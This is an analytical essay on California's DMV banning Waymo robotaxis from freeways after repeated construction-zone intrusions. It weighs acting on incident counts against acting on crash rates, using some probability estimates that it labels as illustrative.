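The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three Waymos drove into a construction zone on 5 November and another tried to get past the patrol cars the next day. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over similar problems, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and restarted in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The DMV called the operations an "imminent hazard". Its rules allow an immediate restriction on that ground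 but don't define the term by a number. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV stressed that the intrusions had recurred after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. People work on foot in these zones, and a regulator who waited for enough injuries to estimate a rate, instead of acting on incidents, would have to let those injuries happen. Recurrence is also evidence about whether the repair worked. AutoSpies, an enthusiast site, describes a later recall filing that lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. If a working repair would leave an average of 1.5 incidents in that time (a figure invented for illustration), the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 6,000. If the eight came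 from only four separate closures, counting each closure once with the same average would raise the chance to about 1 in 15, so the DMV would need to know how many cars made the same mistake at the same place.

One argument for acting on rates rather than counts is that eight incidents could come from 80 closures or 8,000, which imply very different risks. Waymo said the California incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* notes that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile was falling. A regulator who reacts to each visible incident would restrict a growing fleet more and more, even if its cars were getting safer. If passengers then switch to human drivers, total injuries could rise. In Harvard Law School's *Regulating driverless cars*, one speaker says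 that a single incident ended Cruise, and another answers that about 40,000 people die on American roads each year.

The DMV's decision is easier to defend than the end of Cruise's service, because it closed one type of road and left Waymo running on surface streets. Incidents are a good reason to impose a quick, narrow restriction like this one, but a poor guide to when to lift it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and that it will keep testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The rules don't set a required number of successful passes. If those cars passed 300 varied closures without an intrusion or a takeover, the upper bound on the intrusion rate would be about 1 per 100 closures, which may still be too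 high where people are working on foot.
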